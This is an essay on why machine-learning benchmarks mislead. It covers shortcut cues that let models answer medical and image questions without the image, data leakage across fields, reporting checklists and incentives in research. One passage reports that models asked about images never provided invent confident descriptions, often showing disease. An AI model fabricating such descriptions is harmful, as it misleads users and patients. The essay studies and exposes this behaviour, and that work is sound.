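Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that tests built from a model's mistakes guarantee low scores for current models but obscure the abilities that people want to measure. Another model may score higher on such a test just because it has different weaknesses. Bowman and Dahl argue that the field needs larger and better-designed datasets, more reliable labels and more attention to social bias. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that Moritz Hardt's group at the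 Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems formalised the cycle of training a model and collecting examples it gets wrong, and proved that progress can stall after a few rounds.

HellaSwag's later history partly supports the objection. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) cites accuracy of up to 70% for models shown only the four endings, compared with 25% for guessing. *BenchMarker* checked questions against 19 rules that educators use for writing exams and found that every HellaSwag question it audited broke at least two.

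Filtering has worked better for at least one image benchmark. MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images, was filtered to remove those that language models could answer without the image. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found 303 questions (20.2%) on which a group of models was exactly as accurate without the image as with it. If the answers given without the image had been unrelated to the questions, chance would still have produced such ties on 17.0% of the questions, so the excess is only about 48 questions.

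Repairs can also introduce new artifacts. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a widely used exam benchmark, added wrong answers written by language models. Accuracy fell as intended, but *BenchMarker* found that some of the new options were implausible and that some questions now had more than one right answer. *Answer Matching* reports 51% accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a ten-choice benchmark of questions about images, without using the image or the question. It suggests that choices written by language models may make such shortcuts more common. Inference data written by language models had likewise contained stronger cues than data written by people.

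### Medical images nobody showed the model

Nobody appears to have counted how many new benchmarks report a partial-input baseline. The nearest figure comes from *BenchMarker*, which surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found that 23% reported no quality control. Reporting some quality control is a weaker standard than reporting a partial-input baseline, since even a spelling check counts.

Individual examples of good practice are easy to find. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, reports that models scored close to guessing without the scans. It explains the remaining difference by noting that one medical model nearly always answered that it saw no disease, which is right for every healthy patient. *SAW-Bench* (2026) tests a language model without giving it images or video. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) tests models on the answer choices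 alone, on the choices with either the question or the image, and on all three together.

Some established tests look much worse. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research removed the images from diagnostic questions drawn from two medical journals, *NEJM* and *JAMA*. They also selected 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the image.

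| Questions | GPT-5, with image | GPT-5, without | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* | 86.6% | 82.9% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| *NEJM* | 80.9% | 67.6% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| *NEJM*, image essential | 66.3% | 37.7% | 67.4% | 37.1% |

The results in the first two rows are partly legitimate, because each question pairs a brief description of the case with one or more images, and Gu and colleagues think the text alone may be enough to answer many of the *JAMA* questions. The result in the third row is harder to justify, because guessing among five choices would give only 20%. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned which diagnoses are common, or had memorised some of the questions, many of which are online.

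Lucky guesses also inflate the usual summary of such results, which is the share of its score that a model keeps without the image. A fairer measure subtracts the chance score $c$ from both figures:

$$\text{share kept above chance} = \frac{A_{\text{without}} - c}{A_{\text{with}} - c}$$

On the 175 questions, GPT-5 kept 57% of its raw score but only 38% of its score above chance.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that four leading models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six well-known benchmarks when they answered without the images. This is the most widely applicable claim in this literature, but the figure is a ratio of raw scores that aren't corrected for guessing, so correct guesses account for part of it.

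The paper's other findings do not depend on the ratio. When Asadi and colleagues asked about images they had never supplied, models described the missing pictures in confident detail more than 60% of the time. For medical questions, the scans they described tended to show disease. The models did worse when the researchers told them that there was no image and asked for a guess. Designers who filter questions by asking for such guesses may therefore keep some that a model can answer without the image when it is not told that the image is missing.

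Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark for chest X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat every leading multimodal model (one that takes both text and images) and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Contamination is unlikely to be the cause, because the underlying model predated the benchmark by a year. The comparison with radiologists was uneven, since they had not practised on the training questions. As with SNLI's hypothesis-only models, the result shows that the test is badly flawed, but not that the other models used the same cues.

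*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports more mixed results. A text-only model scored 55.3%, higher than two multimodal models but lower than three others, the best of which scored 68.8%. The text-only model answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, a bias that would also have helped its score on the 2015 photograph questions. A text-only model scored 53.75% on the questions in *MedQA-MM* (2026), about the same as a small multimodal model given the images (53.4%) but well below a larger one (68.0%).

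In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), by contrast, removing the images lowered the small models' accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points. Two of them fell to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

As in other partial-input tests, a model that scores well without the image may still use the image when it is provided. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that made a different answer correct. A model that ignored images would have kept its old answers and got nearly all of these questions wrong. GPT-5 got 51.7% right, down from 83.3% with the original images. The image therefore changed many of its answers, though the new images may also have been harder to read.

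### Exams without questions

Researchers have run the equivalent test on text-only exams by hiding the question and leaving the choices. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), GPT-5 answered 55.7% of a set of school science questions correctly this way. Its accuracy was far higher when it saw the questions, so the choices alone cannot explain its full score. The results were more concerning on a set of graduate-level questions, where some models scored about as well without the question as with it.

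Whether such a score is a fault depends on how the model got it. *BenchMarker* gives the example of four choices: styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and pick the can because it is the only drink. Or it might work out that the question is probably about recycling and answer that, which takes some of the intended knowledge. To separate the two cases, the toolkit has models guess the hidden question and flags an item only when they choose the right answer but guess the wrong question.

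*From Small to Large* (2026) found that the strongest of twelve models could reconstruct about a quarter of medical exam questions from their four answer choices. The model may have remembered these questions rather than inferred them. When models had to answer in their own words without seeing the choices, the gap between small models and their larger counterparts grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points. A hospital that compared models by multiple-choice score would therefore underestimate this gap.

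Such a blind test uses a model without further training, so it will miss patterns that a model could learn from the benchmark. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes a stricter check to run before release. The designer splits the test questions into several parts, trains a model on all but one part without the images, scores it on the remaining part, and repeats this for each part. This extends the method that exposed SNLI's cues to benchmarks that have no training set. It cannot find a cue that only the full input reveals, which is the weakness Feng and colleagues demonstrated.

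### Reporting checklists

In medicine, the obvious reform after the Mount Sinai study was to test models on patients from another hospital. Kim, Jang and colleagues reviewed 516 studies of AI for diagnosis from medical images, all published in 2018, and found that only 6% reported external validation (*Design Characteristics of Studies Reporting the Performance of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Diagnostic Analysis of Medical Images*, 2019).

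No later count seems to have used the same method, so the size of any improvement is unknown. In the Cambridge review of COVID-19 papers, 14 of 61 models (23%) had been tested on data from another source. That figure may overstate progress, because the reviewers had already excluded the worst-documented papers.

Researchers now have two checklists for what to report. TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024, has 27 items for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or a patient's future health. Among other things, researchers must state where the data came from, which patients they included, how they split the data between building and testing the model, and whether others can get the data and code. REFORMS, also from 2024, covers any science that uses machine learning and has 32 questions in eight groups. In the group on leakage, researchers must explain how they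 kept training and test data apart, how they dealt with duplicates and related samples, and why the model could legitimately use each input.

Both checklists ask for disclosure. A study that did no external validation can satisfy TRIPOD+AI by stating this plainly, which at least lets readers know.

In *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2022) checked 152 machine-learning studies from 2018 and 2019 against the older, 2015 version of TRIPOD. The median study reported only 38.7% of the applicable items. The 2015 checklist was written mainly for older statistical methods, which explains some of the gaps, but most of its items, such as describing the patients, apply to any model.

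### Counting leakage

The best-known count of leakage comes from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who helped write REFORMS. In 2023 they pooled 22 earlier reviews from 17 fields of science and found at least 294 papers with leakage. They sorted the errors into eight types and proposed "model info sheets", on which researchers would argue that their study had none of them. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports that their running list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024.

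The list grows when someone reviews another field, so its rise from 294 to 648 papers is not evidence that leakage became more common. It also leaves out papers that nobody has reviewed. The list does show that leakage is widespread and that reviewers keep finding it when they look.

To find which types of leakage do the most damage, Roth ran a correct evaluation on each of 2,047 tabular datasets, then repeated it with one deliberate error and compared the AUCs. Rescaling the data before splitting it, the error textbooks warn about most, changed the AUC by at most 0.005. Trying several models and reporting the one that did best on the test data added 0.040 on average. Reporting the best result from ten random starting points added 0.045, but this effect disappeared in datasets of 5,000 rows or more.

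A checklist that gives each error equal space will therefore direct some effort at less important errors. But Roth's ranking holds only for tables of independent rows, and Roth accepts that images, text and grouped data may behave differently. A rescaling step was also one of the two faults that critics found in the cancer microbiome study.

### Old faults in current work

Three recent audits examine datasets in which each class comes from different sources. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examined one of the most popular public collections for training fake-news detectors. Its 21,417 real articles all come from Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The early COVID-19 X-ray datasets also drew each class from different sources.

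Published detectors often exceed 99% accuracy on this collection. Verma's classifier, which used only each article's subject label and none of its text, made no mistakes because the real and fake articles have different labels. The agency's name also appeared in 99.2% of the real articles. In a simple random split, 19.4% of the test articles were copies of training articles.

Removing all three faults lowered the score only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, where 1 is perfect. Even a simple word-counting model can recognise Reuters' house style. On LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked claims, the detectors had AUCs of 0.54 to 0.57, which is close to guessing. LIAR's claims are much shorter than news articles, so the change of format may account for part of the drop.

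In *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025) reviewed 101 papers from 2017 to 2023 that used DEAP, a dataset for recognising emotions from electrical activity in the brain. The papers were among the most cited of each year. Khan and colleagues found at least one of four serious errors in 88 of them (87%).

The most common error, in 58 papers, was to cut each one-minute recording into short pieces and divide the pieces at random between the training and test data. Pieces of the same recording ended up in both, so a model could succeed by recognising the recording. When Khan and colleagues reproduced the effect, their classifier's accuracy on whole recordings was about 53%, little better than chance. With pieces divided at random, accuracy exceeded 90% at six pieces per recording and was nearly perfect at sixty. When they kept all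 the pieces of a recording together, accuracy stayed at about 52% regardless of the number of pieces.

Researchers put the electrodes on a watermelon, recorded it for over an hour, divided the recording into 40 mock trials and gave each a random emotion label. Splitting the data randomly into training and test sets made even these labels look predictable. A different error, tuning the classifier's settings with the test data included, raised accuracy on the watermelon data from 50.5% to 77.6%.

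Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *When Cell Crops Share a Parent*, found the same fault in datasets for cervical cancer screening. These contain thousands of small pictures of single cells, cut from far fewer microscope images. Cells from the same image share its stain, lighting and focus. If an image yields $k$ cells and each has a chance $q$ of going into the test set, the chance that a given test cell has a relative in the training set is

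$$1 - q^{\,k-1}$$

With four cells per image and a fifth of the data held back for testing, that is 99.2%.

The effect of leakage varied widely between datasets. Splitting by cell raised average accuracy on SIPaKMeD from 96.2% to 97.1%, while on CRIC it raised accuracy from 78.4% to 90.5%. A controlled experiment on SIPaKMeD confirmed that the gain came from the related cells and not from the greater variety of images that a random split also provides. Nobody has run that experiment on CRIC. The networks placed 21.8% of their attention outside the cell with or without leakage, so a researcher checking a result with heatmaps would have missed the problem.

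### What the brain-signal papers say about peer review

Khan and colleagues blame peer review as well as the researchers. Only eight of the 101 papers supplied working links to code or models, so the team identified the errors almost entirely from the published text, where reviewers could have seen them too.

Some evaluation errors take only a minute to find. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation"*, criticises a 2021 paper on drones that recognise distress signals, which reported over 99% accuracy. The researchers had filmed six people and held back 10% of the data for testing. Since 10% of six people is less than one person, the data can't have been split by person, and the same people must have been in both the training and test sets.

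But the review of DEAP papers cannot measure how well peer review works, because it includes only papers that passed. Reviewers may have rejected many others for the same errors. Khan and colleagues had two people check each paper for four named faults, and still had to infer some errors from loose wording. A volunteer reviewer with a general brief would find these faults harder to spot, so there is a case for giving reviewers a short list of faults to check.

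### Benchmark quality as a whole

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the widest survey of language-model benchmarks, examined whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are supposed to measure, a property called construct validity. The researchers searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024, and 29 experts read the 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

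| What the paper did | Share of 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it tested | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Reused data from earlier benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Compared its results with those on similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Reported uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |

The last figure is the most damning, because it needs no judgement about what counts as evidence and would take almost no effort to improve. A difference of two points between models on a few hundred questions can easily be luck. The 53.4% is harder to interpret, because it includes papers that merely argue that their tasks are realistic, and because two experts coding the same paper agreed only moderately well. The survey also charts how many papers discussed construct validity each year, but the shares in the table pool all the years,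 so they don't show whether practice improved.

According to the summary of Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Moritz Hardt, who published a book on benchmarks that year, thinks they are "fundamentally broken" but can be fixed. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts the standard criticisms, including that models exploit artifacts, but asks why benchmarks still drove so much progress. He answers that a benchmark may rank models correctly even when its scores are unreliable. Researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era networks on ImageNot, a deliberately different and noisy dataset of the same size, and the networks ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

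In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues presented a new ImageNet test set, made by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every network they tested was 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it. Roth takes this as a sign that years of reusing the old test set had inflated scores. Recht's group concluded instead that the new pictures were slightly harder, because the networks that did best on the old test also did best on the new one.

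Artifacts can change how models rank, however. On Verma's fake-news collection, the language model DistilBERT beat a simple word-counting model on familiar topics. On unfamiliar topics, with the same mix of real and fake articles, DistilBERT scored 0.689 and the simple model scored 0.943. DistilBERT had learned the shortcut more thoroughly, so the test on familiar topics ranked the two in the wrong order. Hardt's evidence comes mostly from image classifiers that all trained on the same data, and he does not extend it to today's language models. These models train on different and often undisclosed text, so one may outrank another because it has seen more material like the test. He suggests giving every model the same practice material before testing it, which would even out preparation but is difficult for outsiders to do with a closed model.

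### Why change has been slow

Cost probably explains some of the delay, since finding a second photograph for every question or getting X-rays from another hospital takes money and permission. But cost doesn't explain why researchers skip the simplest checks. The MMStar audit needed one extra run per model, without images. Verma's most revealing test used a single spreadsheet column, and Ghosh and colleagues can calculate a dataset's exposure to leakage before anyone trains a model.

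Lack of expertise probably matters more in fields that use machine learning as a borrowed tool. Khan and colleagues suggest this for brain-signal research, and the variety of fields on Kapoor and Narayanan's list is consistent with it. Lack of expertise is a poor explanation for these faults at the laboratories that build the leading models, where researchers know them well.

There is some direct evidence for the role of incentives. Of the DEAP papers, 21 included a table comparing their result with earlier ones, and only four listed a score better than their own. Thirteen left out at least three better published models. When a new method has to beat the last one to look publishable, a researcher who splits the data correctly and gets 52% is at a disadvantage against dozens of papers that report 90%. These omissions show selective reporting rather than deliberate leakage, but leakage makes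 it easier to get the top score.

Even people who know that a test is faulty keep using it because they need comparable scores. A new model's score means little without older models' scores on the same test, which is one reason developers went on reporting SWE-bench Verified after OpenAI had abandoned it. The SIPaKMeD results partly justify this habit, since the twelve networks ranked in nearly the same order under both ways of splitting the data. But researchers can keep the old score and add a better one. Bean and colleagues recommend that anyone who revises a benchmark report results on both versions and explain what changed.
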